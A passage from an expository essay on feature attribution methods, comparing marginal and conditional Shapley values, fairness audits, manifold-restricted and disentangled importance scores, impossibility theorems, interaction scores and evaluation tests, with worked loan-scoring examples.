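*Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2021) shows how arbitrary such scores can be. Suppose income and education were equal for every applicant. The models 3·x1 and 103·x1 − 100·x2 would then give every real applicant the same score. For our applicant, the marginal Shapley values are 3 and 0 under the first model, and 103 and −100 under the second. The conditional values are 1.5 and 1.5 under both. In general, if the data obey an exact constraint, we can use it to rewrite a model in many ways without changing its output on real data. Only the marginal values differ between these versions. Frye and colleagues conclude that conditional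 values reflect a model's dependence on the information in a feature rather than its algebraic dependence on the feature.

They also tested marginal and conditional Shapley values on outlier detection. In 99% of their simulated cases, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden signal, which took one of two opposite values. In the remaining 1%, the first five features read the opposite of the other fifteen. A model learned to identify these outliers perfectly. The correct explanation of an outlier gives the five largest scores to the five features that disagree with the rest. Marginal values failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often.

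The marginal calculation goes wrong because it creates outliers. If we keep some features of an ordinary case and fill in the rest from a random one, the random case has the opposite signal half the time, so the combination looks abnormal. This test is fairer than the earlier ones that treated one side's formula as correct, since the right answer follows from how the researchers made the data. Still, the task was to explain why a case breaks the usual correlations, and a method that ignores those correlations is poorly suited to that.

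Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues still raise this objection in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), and propose replacing free shuffling with conditional permutation importance, knockoffs, or ALE plots restricted to avoid extrapolation. Readers may prefer the simpler scores, however. In the study reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts compared several kinds of Shapley value and gave the highest clarity ratings to a version that draws every missing feature separately, which breaks even more correlations than marginal values do.

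### Two bad options, or two purposes

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) accept the objections to both sides. They call the choice a catch-22 and conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of importance.

They object to marginal values for the reason given above, but their example makes impossible inputs unavoidable. Data scientists often add features computed from other features, such as the ratio of an applicant's debt to their income. When we set the debt and the income but draw the ratio from another applicant, the three numbers are almost always inconsistent.

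Their case against conditional values is that the scores depend on which columns we list as features. Suppose the lender's file also records the age at which each applicant left school, and that this age and the years of education determine each other exactly. The model ignores both. Here are our applicant's conditional Shapley values with and without the extra column:

| Features listed | Income | Education | School-leaving age |
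|---|---|---|---|
| income, education | 1.8 | 1.2 | – |
| income, education, school-leaving age | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Income keeps its full 3 points only when it comes first, which now happens in a third of the orders instead of half. If k columns, including education itself, carry the same information as education, income scores (3 + 0.6k)/(k + 1). This approaches 0.6 as k grows, even though the model and the applicant stay the same. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of one model could reach different figures this way. If education were the sensitive feature, an auditor would report 0.8 for education with the duplicate listed and 1.2 without it. Asymmetric Shapley values avoid the problem if we know that one column is a consequence of the other, but Kumar and colleagues consider the need for this knowledge a limitation too.

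Chen and colleagues, two of whom had created SHAP, replied in 2020 that neither version is flawed and that the choice depends on the purpose. They recommended marginal values, which are "true to the model", for understanding a particular model, and conditional values, which are "true to the data", for learning about the world through a model. They supported this with three studies.

#### Mortality

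The first study used health survey data on 25,535 people. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Body mass index had a marginal value of zero but a nonzero conditional value, because it is correlated with features that the model uses. Including it among the scored features also lowered the other features' scores, an effect that Kumar and colleagues had objected to. Chen and colleagues think conditional values could still help detect hidden reliance on a sensitive feature.

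#### Loans

In the second study, they trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their population means, one after another, and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much faster with the ranking by marginal Shapley values.

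The marginal ranking was certain to do at least as well as any other in this test. A logistic regression is linear on the log-odds scale, so the marginal Shapley value of feature j is βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), which is exactly how much the log-odds fall when we set the feature to its mean. The test sets features to their means in ranked order, so no other ranking can reduce the log-odds faster.

The result illustrates how conditional values can mislead someone who plans to edit a form. For example, an applicant to our lender with an income of 0.2 and an education of 1 scores 0.6. The conditional values are −0.6 for income and 1.2 for education, so education ranks first, yet setting it to its mean does not change the score.

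#### Drug response

In the third study, Chen and colleagues tested which scores help a biologist find the right genes. They used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, chose 40 genes at random, and defined a simulated drug response as the sum of those 40 genes' measurements plus noise. They then trained a lasso model and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, once with conditional values and once with marginal values. At each position, the conditional ranking had recovered more of the 40 true genes.

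The advantage depends on the lasso, a type of regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights. If two genes are nearly identical, giving one of them a weight of 1 adds the same penalty as giving each a weight of 1/2. Splitting the weight therefore has little advantage, and the lasso often keeps only one gene. When it keeps the wrong one, the true gene gets a marginal value of zero, but its conditional value still gives it a share of the credit.

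Training the model with a different penalty solves the same problem. The elastic net also penalises the squares of the weights, which add up to 1 for a single weight of 1 but only 1/2 for two weights of 1/2, so correlated genes share the weight. Chen and colleagues found that marginal values recovered more true genes for an elastic net than for the lasso, and performed about as well as conditional values for the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours. If a model gives no weight to relevant genes, a biologist may therefore do better to change the model than the score.

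#### How far the reply succeeds

The distinction between purposes is sound, and an experiment by Frye and colleagues supports it outside linear models. They trained a random forest to predict LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of these features and computed Shapley values from the gains in accuracy. These values matched the original forest's conditional values. Frye and colleagues show that this happens because, for the best possible model, the conditional value function gives the true probability of the outcome given the known features. A good model's conditional values therefore show which features predict the target, but little about that model in particular.

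But each method keeps its drawback even when we know our purpose. We can use conditional values to learn about the data, but we still have to decide which columns to list. Learning about a program from marginal values still requires running it on impossible cases. Chen and colleagues could not test how serious this second drawback is, because all three of their studies used linear models, where extrapolation does no damage.

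### Proxies for a protected attribute

The choice of reading can decide whether an audit finds discrimination. Suppose a lender's customers belong to two equally large groups, and that 90% of each group live in their own neighbourhood. The lender scores applicants by neighbourhood alone. We code group and neighbourhood as 1 or −1, and the score is the neighbourhood's code. An applicant has a 1 for both, so they score 1. The readings give these results for group membership:

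| Reading | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the model | change the group entry on the form | no change; marginal Shapley value 0 |
| Association | compare the groups' average scores | 0.8 and −0.8; conditional Shapley value 0.4 |
| Effect in the world | change membership itself | causal Shapley value 0.4 if membership alone explains where people live, 0 if it has no effect on this |
| Counterfactual sensitivity | ask how this applicant would have scored as a member of the other group | the same in the same neighbourhood; otherwise it depends on where they would have lived |

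The marginal value of 0 correctly shows that the program ignores the group entry, but that isn't enough to clear the lender. The conditional value of 0.4 shows that scores differ between groups, but any feature that differs between them could produce such a value, including one with a good business justification, and the value doesn't identify neighbourhood as the proxy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor can also find proxies in simpler ways, such as checking correlations.

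A developer can deliberately give a sensitive feature a reassuring score of zero while barely changing the model's predictions. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalizing it whenever changing only the sex entry changed the output. The global marginal Shapley value for sex fell to zero, but the new network made the same prediction as the old one for more than 98% of people, and its accuracy was unchanged. Any gap between men's and women's predictions must have stayed almost the same, because other features carry much of the same information as sex. The two networks had similar conditional Shapley values.

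Whether the second network is fairer depends on what fairness requires. Raskutti and colleagues show that common fairness criteria each demand that the protected attribute, or a proxy for it, be irrelevant in a particular sense:

| Criterion | Requirement | Kind of irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | the output is independent of the attribute | association |
| Equalized odds | the same, among people with the same true outcome | association, given the target |
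| Equality of opportunity | the same, only among people with the favourable outcome | association, given the target |
| Proxy fairness | no feature carries information about the attribute beyond the other features | association with the attribute |
| Individual fairness | changing the attribute slightly, with all else fixed, leaves the output alone | effect on the model |
| Counterfactual fairness | intervening on the attribute leaves the output's distribution alone | effect in the world |

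The neighbourhood lender satisfies individual fairness in this sense but violates demographic parity. Equalized odds can also conflict with demographic parity. If two groups repay at different rates, a model that predicts repayment perfectly violates demographic parity but satisfies equalized odds, because everyone with the same outcome gets the same output.

A Shapley value is often the wrong statistic even when it reflects the right reading of importance. Demographic parity concerns what we learn about the output from the attribute alone, which is the attribute's contribution when we add it first. In the example, this is 0.8. The conditional Shapley value averages it with the attribute's contribution when we add it after neighbourhood, which is 0.

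The proxy criterion, like LOCO, misses duplicated information. If the lender also records each applicant's local branch, and branch and neighbourhood determine each other, both columns pass, although either one alone would reveal most applicants' group.

### Attempts at a middle way

One way to keep the intervention but avoid the impossible cases is to throw those cases away. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, define a value function called ManifoldShap:

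$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\ X \in \mathcal{Z}]$$

Here 𝒵 is a region of realistic cases. If the intervention concerns only the program's inputs, we draw the missing features from the population, as for marginal values, and then discard any combination outside 𝒵. Unlike with marginal values, if two models differ by at most δ inside 𝒵, their value functions are guaranteed to differ by at most δ too, however much the models disagree elsewhere.

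The drawback is that an unused feature can receive credit again. For our applicant, let 𝒵 be the region that holds the densest 95% of applicants. With education set to 1, we keep only incomes between −0.54 and 2.14, which average 0.44 instead of 0. Education then scores 0.66, roughly halfway between its marginal and conditional values. If 𝒵 holds 99.9% of applicants, education scores 0.26. A larger region brings the scores closer to the marginal ones but admits more unrealistic cases. Taufiq and colleagues leave this trade-off to the user.

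They tested it with a target equal to x1 and a second feature that had a correlation of 0.85 with x1. The table gives the share of 500 cases in which each method ranked the second feature first. In the altered model, the second feature affects the output, but only outside a region estimated to hold 99.9% of the data:

| Model | Marginal | ManifoldShap | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| depends on x1 alone | 0% | 4% | over 30% |
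| altered outside the realistic region | over 50% | about 10% | more than ManifoldShap |

Taufiq and colleagues also studied deliberate deception, using records of 6,172 criminal defendants from the COMPAS dataset. Their classifier relied only on race for realistic cases and switched to two invented columns for unrealistic ones. Marginal values ranked an invented column first more often than race. So did conditional values, because the invented columns were correlated with race. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and never ranked an invented column first. But the test favored ManifoldShap, because they used the same region to decide where the classifier would switch and which cases to discard, and so removed exactly the cases where it used the invented columns. An auditor would have to guess where the switch happens.

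Chen and colleagues had suggested a different way out. Marginal and conditional values agree when features are independent, so we could rewrite the model in terms of independent underlying factors. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, do this for global scores, in three steps:

1. Transform the features into equally many independent variables, Z.
2. Score each Zⱼ by how much the best prediction still varies when we know all the other Z's.
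3. Pass these scores back to the original features, according to how strongly each feature changes with each Zⱼ.

If η(Z) is the best prediction of the target from Z, and S_l(Z) is the average value of feature l given Z, the score for feature l is

$$\phi_l = \sum_j E\left[\mathrm{Var}(\eta(Z) \mid Z_{-j}) \left(\frac{\partial S_l}{\partial z_j}\right)^2\right]$$

In the loan example, the standard transformation gives income = 0.89·Z₁ + 0.45·Z₂ and education = 0.45·Z₁ + 0.89·Z₂. The squares of these weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the lender's model is the best predictor of repayment, Z₁ scores 9·0.8 = 7.2 and Z₂ scores 9·0.2 = 1.8. Income then gets 0.8·7.2 + 0.2·1.8 = 6.12, and education gets 0.2·7.2 + 0.8·1.8 = 2.88. These are the global conditional Shapley values we found earlier. The new method therefore gives credit to the unused feature, as conditional Shapley values do, when a linear model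 uses only one of two normally distributed features.

Du and colleagues simulated a similar case with ten features and a target of 5·x1 plus noise, so the predictable variance was 25. Only x2 was correlated with x1. At a correlation of 0.2, every method they compared picked out x1. At 0.8, the LOCO score for x1 shrank, because a model without x1 could use x2 instead. By their formulas, the exact LOCO score for x1 falls from 24 at the weaker correlation to 9 at the stronger one. Under Disentangled Feature Importance, the exact score for x1 falls from 24.5 to 17, while the score for x2 rises from 0.5 to 8. The estimates followed this pattern.

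In a second simulation, the target was 5·cos(x1) + 5·cos(x2) plus noise. Only the Disentangled Feature Importance scores added up to nearly all of the predictable variance. The estimated Shapley values fell well short because they are hard to estimate, whereas exact Shapley values would have added up to the total. Disentangled Feature Importance has a practical advantage here because it requires neither retraining on subsets of features nor sampling from conditional distributions.

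But it doesn't satisfy the dummy axiom, and its scores depend on the chosen transformation. Du and colleagues use one that moves the data as little as possible, but their theory also covers transformations that take the features in a chosen order. If we take income first in the loan example, so that Z₁ is income and Z₂ is the part of education that income doesn't predict, income scores 9 and education 5.76. If we take education first, income scores 4.85 and education still scores 5.76, so education ranks higher even though the model uses only income. Du and colleagues accept that each transformation defines a different quantity and recommend reporting which one was used.

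They also limit what the scores can be used for. They studied HIV's resistance to an antibody, using 611 virus samples and 832 features in 14 groups. The three highest-scoring groups were correlated with one another, and all described the antibody's binding site or changes related to it. A high score means a group carries predictive information, possibly the same information as the other two. It doesn't show that a laboratory needs to measure all three, or that altering any of them would change the virus's resistance.

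## Nonlinear models: whether one number per feature can be enough

The lender's model adds up one term per feature, so an extra unit of income adds 3 points whatever the applicant's education. In models with interactions, the effect of changing one feature depends on the others, so it is less clear that any share of the output belongs to a single feature.

This doubt also arose in genetics, where people asked how much of a man's height came from his genes and how much from his environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, an essay first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. If one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin argues that when causes interact, we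 can't say how much of an individual result each one produced.

### Dividing a product

The simplest interaction is a product. Let f = x1·x2, and take the case (2, 3), where the output is 6. We can picture the output as the area of a rectangle that is 2 wide and 3 high. Attribution methods give these scores:

| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
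| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Fall in output when we set only this feature to 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Shapley value or Integrated Gradients, baseline (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Integrated Gradients comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. We move in a straight line from the baseline b to the case x, average the slope for each feature along the way, and multiply by the distance that the feature has moved:

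$$IG_j = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(b + \alpha(x - b)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

The line from (0, 0) passes through the points (2α, 3α). The slope for x1 is the value of x2, which rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5. Multiplying this average by the distance x1 moves, which is 2, gives x1 a score of 3. The slope for x2 averages 1 and x2 moves a distance of 3, so its score is also 3.

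From (1, 1), the output rises from 1 to 6, which leaves 5 points to divide. Changing x1 adds 1 if x1 changes first and 3 if it changes second, so its Shapley value is 2. Changing x2 adds 2 or 4, so it scores 3. We can see where these numbers come from by writing the change in output as

$$f(x) - f(b) = b_2(x_1 - b_1) + b_1(x_2 - b_2) + (x_1 - b_1)(x_2 - b_2)$$

The first term is what x1 adds alone, the second is what x2 adds alone, and the third, the joint term, appears only when both change. Starting from (1, 1), the terms are 1, 2 and 2. Starting from (0, 0), they are 0, 0 and 6, so the whole output comes from the joint term. Both methods split the joint term equally between x1 and x2.

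The product doesn't have to be split equally between the features. Suppose we move from the baseline to the case along some path and credit each feature with the change in output that its own movement produces. If we start at (0, 0) and change x1 first, the output stays at 0 until x2 changes, so x2 gets all 6 points. If we change x2 first, x1 gets all 6. In the rectangle picture, the path runs between opposite corners and divides the area into one piece per feature, so we can produce any split by choosing the path.

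Sundararajan and colleagues call these *path methods*. Janzing and colleagues explain that any method that satisfies a standard list of axioms must be a path method or an average of several. The list includes completeness (the scores sum to the difference from the baseline) and a score of zero for inputs the model ignores. Integrated Gradients uses the straight-line path, while the Shapley value averages over the paths that change one feature at a time. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to features with the same role and the same values, though an average over several paths can also do this.

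Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree for the product, but differ for f = min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). On the straight line from the baseline to the input, x1 is always the smaller value, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole output of 1. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because neither raises the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these answers seems "somewhat subjective", which fits Lewontin's argument. The rule determines how to divide the joint part, and we can't check that division against the model.

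As with causal Shapley values, a conventional split can be a reasonable way to share credit, but it doesn't predict what happens when a feature changes. The product x1·x2 and the additive model 1.5·x1 + x2 both output 6 at (2, 3), and in both, each feature scores 3 against a baseline of (0, 0). Doubling x1 adds 6 to the product but only 3 to the additive model's output.

### Saturation and cancellation

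Even with a single feature, attribution methods can give different scores if the output levels off, which is called *saturation*. Let f = min(x, 1) and x = 2. The gradient is 0, because the output stays at 1 for any x above 1. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of 0 multiplies the average slope along the path by the distance. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the score is 1/2 × 2 = 1.

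Sundararajan and colleagues use this function to argue against gradients. They require a feature to get a nonzero score whenever the case and the baseline differ only in that feature and have different outputs. This makes sense if we want to know why the output is 1 and not 0. But if we want to know whether a slightly lower x would have changed the output, we need the gradient, which is 0 here, meaning that it would not have. With a baseline of 1.5, Integrated Gradients would also give 0.

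A score can also be zero because positive and negative effects cancel. For the earlier product at (2, 3), but with a baseline of (0, −3), changing x1 first lowers the output from 0 to −6, and changing it second raises the output from 0 to 6. The Shapley value of x1 is therefore 0, and so is its Integrated Gradients score, because x2 averages zero along the path. Yet each extra unit of x1 would add 3 to the output, and setting x1 to 0 would lower the output from 6 to 0.

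Averaging over a population can hide an effect in the same way, which is why the partial dependence curve of a product can be flat. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, simulated a target with a similar interaction:

$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2\,\mathbf{1}[X_3 \ge 0] + \text{noise}$$

The slope for X2 is −5 when X3 is negative, which is half the time, and 5 otherwise. A tree-based model trained on 1,000 cases had an almost flat partial dependence curve for X2, although a scatterplot of the data showed that X2 mattered.

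The flat curve depends on the population as well as the model. If X3 were positive in 90% of cases, the average slope would be 0.9·5 − 0.1·5 = 4. Lewontin describes the same dependence for two genotypes whose growth curves cross as temperature rises. Neither is better on average over the full temperature range, but in a population that lives mostly in the cold, a statistical analysis would show a strong effect of genotype and very little interaction.

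### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for an important class of questions, no way of reading attribution scores, however clever, can guarantee better results than guessing.

The questions concern how the output responds when one feature changes by up to some amount δ and the other features stay the same. Someone sees only the attribution for one case and has to choose between two possible behaviours, such as an output that rises with the feature and one that falls. The theorem makes two assumptions about the method:

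- It is *complete*, so the scores sum to the output minus the average output at the baseline.
- It is *linear*, so if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated Gradients and marginal Shapley values satisfy both. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes some values of the feature outside the range in question, and that the model could be any function in a class rich enough to include models that show either behaviour near the case and consist of a few straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough.

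Let *sensitivity* be the probability of choosing the second behaviour when it is the true one, and *specificity* the probability of choosing the first when that is true. Both are worst cases over all the models with the given behaviour. For any rule that uses only the attribution,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the scores and chooses the second behaviour with probability τ has a sensitivity of τ and a specificity of 1 − τ, so random guessing achieves the best possible guarantee.

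Models with a single feature are enough to show why. Here are three models at x = 2, with a baseline of 0:

| Model | Score | Slope at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| min(x, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| x up to 1.5, then 3 − x | 1 | −1 |

With one feature, completeness fixes the score at f(2) − f(0), which is 1 for all three models, so we can't tell from the score whether raising x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Models with more features have the same problem, because linearity lets us add any function of the other features without changing this feature's score.

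Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to three tasks. The first is telling whether the output is sensitive to very small changes in a feature. The second is deciding whether to raise or lower a feature to get a higher output, which is a simple form of recourse. The third is detecting reliance on a spurious feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

#### What "no better than guessing" means

The theorem concerns what these scores can guarantee. It doesn't imply that people who use them are wrong half the time, because a rule for interpreting the scores can work well on many models and still fail on others with the same scores. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result for models of the form a·xⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

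In 2022, they also tested neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. For the recourse task, they moved one feature by up to a tenth of its range in each direction and recorded which direction gave the higher average output. They then tried to predict this direction by checking whether the feature's score exceeded a threshold. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all experiments, including those on spurious features. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the case) did much better on some tabular data, but no method did well on images.

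The recourse test used a crude rule, though. A loan applicant with an income of −1 gets a marginal score of −3 for income because their income is below average, even though a higher income would raise the model's output. Dividing the score by their distance from the average, −1, gives the correct slope of 3. The rule can therefore fail even for a linear model, which may account for some of the poor results. This failure may also help explain why Integrated Gradients did better when the baseline set every feature to its minimum, since no feature can then be below its baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues chose the rule because other researchers had used scores this way. The theorem covers every rule, including ones that divide by the distance.

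#### What the theorem leaves untouched

If we know a model is linear, we can recover its slopes from the scores. For small enough changes, the gradient predicts how the output will change in any model that has a gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues also prove. The theorem doesn't affect whether scores can divide the difference between an output and its baseline among the features.

As stated, the result doesn't cover conditional Shapley values when features are correlated, because those values aren't linear in the required sense. For example, the lender's model is a sum of separate functions, and education's function is zero, yet education gets a conditional score of 1.2. But conditional values have the same weakness in the three models above, which have no other feature to condition on.

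*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising because nobody should expect a simple additive summary to describe a highly nonlinear model, but the third model in the table has only one bend. The paper also reports that per-feature scores fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds that no ranking of nearly collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete.

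### Requirements that contradict each other

Other theorems show that reasonable requirements for a score can conflict. In *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) begin by requiring that the global value of each set of features be the average of its local values, and that each feature's global importance be the average of its local importance. Without this link, age could be crucial to a loan model overall but irrelevant for every borrower, which would be strange.

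These requirements conflict with a score called marginal contribution importance (MCI), which is the largest amount that a feature adds to any set of other features. MCI is meant for learning about data, where we don't want to overlook a useful feature because others carry the same information. It is also the only score that satisfies three conditions:

- A feature's score is at least what it adds to all the other features together.
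- Removing other features from the list never raises its score.
- The scores are as low as the first two conditions allow.

Suppose there are two cases and two features, with these values:

| Known features | Case A | Case B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| second | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

The first feature's largest contribution is 1 in case A, when the second feature is already known, and 1 in case B, when the first feature is added first. Its average local score is therefore 1. But in the column of averages, its largest contribution is 0.5, because the largest contribution comes from a different set in each case. Shapley values avoid this mismatch because they average contributions instead of taking the largest. The first feature's Shapley value is 0.5 in both cases and in the column of averages.

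The second contradiction arises even in linear models. Suppose a dataset records height in both centimetres and inches, and height alone determines the target. One model uses only the centimetres and another uses only the inches, and both predict perfectly. We might require that:

- a feature that a model ignores scores zero;
- a feature is as important to a perfect model as it is to the target;
- if a set of features has any value, at least one of them gets a nonzero score.

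Inches score zero in the first model, and centimetres score zero in the second. By the second requirement, both columns must be unimportant to the target, and by the third, they have no value together, even though they determine the target. The dispute over unused features therefore reflects a proven contradiction between the requirements. Marginal Shapley values fail the second requirement, and conditional ones fail the first. Harel and colleagues don't claim that their requirements are the only possible ones, but anyone who wants a single score for both the model and the data has to drop at least one of them.

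### Interaction scores

One response to these problems is to report the joint part separately. For features i and j and a set S of other features, the interaction is what the pair adds beyond the sum of their separate contributions:

$$\delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

The Shapley interaction averages this over the sets S. In the version used by *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026), with d features, each member of the pair receives half:

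$$\psi_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 2)!}{2\,(d-1)!}\,\delta_{ij}(S)$$

Subtracting a feature's interactions from its Shapley value leaves its *main effect*. For the product with a baseline of (0, 0), both main effects are 0 and the interaction is 6. For 1.5·x1 + x2, the main effects are 3 and 3 and the interaction is 0. The interaction score thus distinguishes these two models, which have the same Shapley values. It also distinguishes AND from OR, whose interactions at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0) are 1 and −1.

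Interactions between pairs of features aren't always enough to explain a model. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes n-Shapley values, which include interactions among up to n features. With 20 features, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so the explanation soon becomes too long to read.

Some researchers still want one score per feature but think the interaction shouldn't always be split equally. In *Aumann-SHAP*, Belahcen and Mussard (2026) divide each feature's move from the baseline to the case into small steps and compute Shapley values for the steps. For example, let f = x1²·x2 change from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Neither feature raises the output alone, so an equal split gives each 1/2. With two steps per feature, x1 gets 7/12, and as the steps shrink, its share approaches 2/3, which is its Integrated Gradients score. On a German credit dataset, using steps changed the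 ranking of features in 12.3% of cases.

Belahcen and Mussard call the equal split biased, but that assumes the small-step answer is correct. Their method treats the features as moving towards the case together, at the same relative speed. An applicant might instead clear a bad credit record years before opening a bank account. The method therefore replaces one convention with another that takes more account of the model's shape.

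An interaction score also doesn't show how a feature acts. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, points out that OR with both inputs on and AND with one input off have the same interaction. Suppose each input is 1 half the time, independently of the other, and compare the role of x1 in the two cases:

| | OR at (1, 1) | AND at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of x1 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
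| Interaction between x1 and x2 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Effect of x1 when x2 is unknown | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Effect of x1 when x2 is known | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of x2 when x1 is unknown | 1/4 | −1/4 |

Under OR, x1 is redundant because x2 already turns the output on, while under AND, x2 blocks x1. Only the last row separates the two cases. Oh uses these three effects to label each feature as inactive, standalone, amplified, redundant, gated (blocked by another feature) or reversed.

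In tests on simulated data, interaction values alone never distinguished substitution from gating, while the labels identified them about three-quarters of the time. On real datasets, 45% to 57% of pairs of features with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels. Oh's method was slightly worse than existing scores at finding which features interact, and similar labels built from Shapley interactions worked about as well as Oh's. The improvement therefore comes mainly from reporting several effects instead of one.

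### Effect curves

Lewontin recommended studying the *norm of reaction*, which shows the result for each genotype in each environment. In his example, fruit fly larvae were raised at three temperatures, and the survival curves of different genotypes crossed, so no single number could describe the effect of either genotype or temperature. He noted that we can't measure such curves for complex human traits because we can't raise the same genotype in many environments. We can measure them for a computer model by running the same case again with any value we like.

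Goldstein and colleagues do this with individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots. They draw one curve for each case, changing one feature and keeping the others fixed. Averaging these curves gives the partial dependence curve. In their simulation, the flat average combined rising lines for cases with a positive X3 and falling lines for the rest. In a model of Boston house prices, the average curve for the age of homes was also nearly flat, but predicted prices tended to rise with age in areas where homes had many rooms and fall where they had few.

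The plots also show when a simpler summary is enough. If a feature doesn't interact with the others, all its curves have the same shape and differ only in height, so one curve describes its effect on every case. If that curve is a straight line, its slope is enough. This matches the one exception Lewontin allowed, in which the effects of genes and environment add up.

ICE plots show only one feature at a time, and changing that feature while keeping the rest fixed can create the unrealistic combinations that make permutation importance unreliable. Goldstein and colleagues colour the curves by a second feature to show whether the two features interact, but the analyst has to choose the second feature.

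### Asking a narrower question

We can often avoid attribution by running the model on the change we care about, as when we recalculated the loan applicant's score with a corrected income. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this. They criticise a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on estimated survival. We can test that claim directly by dropping the criterion and estimating survival again.

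Questions about a whole range of changes need more runs. Suppose we want to know whether a model responds to a feature anywhere in a range of width δ. We try n random values from the range and conclude that it responds if the output ever changes. This test never raises a false alarm. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, the probability of detecting a response of size ε is at least

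$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a response of 0.01, five runs are enough for a 92% chance of detection. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a similar test takes about 20,000 runs. We also need to know L, the limit on how sharply the output can change. Without such a limit, the model might respond only in a very narrow part of the range, and any fixed number of runs could miss it.

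## What experiments can show about the meaning of a score

We can check a claim about one particular change by running the model, but to check an attribution score we first have to decide what the right score would have been. The data don't include the right score, so every test of attributions needs its own standard, which depends on a reading of "important". A method can fail a test because it computes its quantity badly, or because it accurately computes a different quantity from the one the test uses as its standard, as in the simulation by Raskutti and colleagues.

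### Removing features and watching the result

In a *deletion* test, we remove a case's features one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring one, and record the model's output after each step. The sooner the output falls, the better the ranking. An *insertion* test starts with an empty case and adds the features back. Both tests keep the model fixed, so a ranking scores well when it orders features by their effect on the model's output.

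A *retraining* test, such as ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the top-ranked features from the whole dataset, trains a new model on the rest and measures how much worse it predicts than the original. The new model can use any remaining feature that carries the same information as the removed ones, so a ranking does well only if it puts all the features that carry that information near the top.

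Suppose the lender's records contain a second column that exactly copies income, and the program ignores it. Here are two rankings for our applicant, who scores 3:

- Ranking A: income, education, copy
- Ranking B: copy, income, education

The deletion test sets each removed feature to its mean, and the retraining test measures the mean squared error in predicting the repayment score:

| Features removed | Output, A | Output, B | Error after retraining, A | Error after retraining, B |
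|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 12.24 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |

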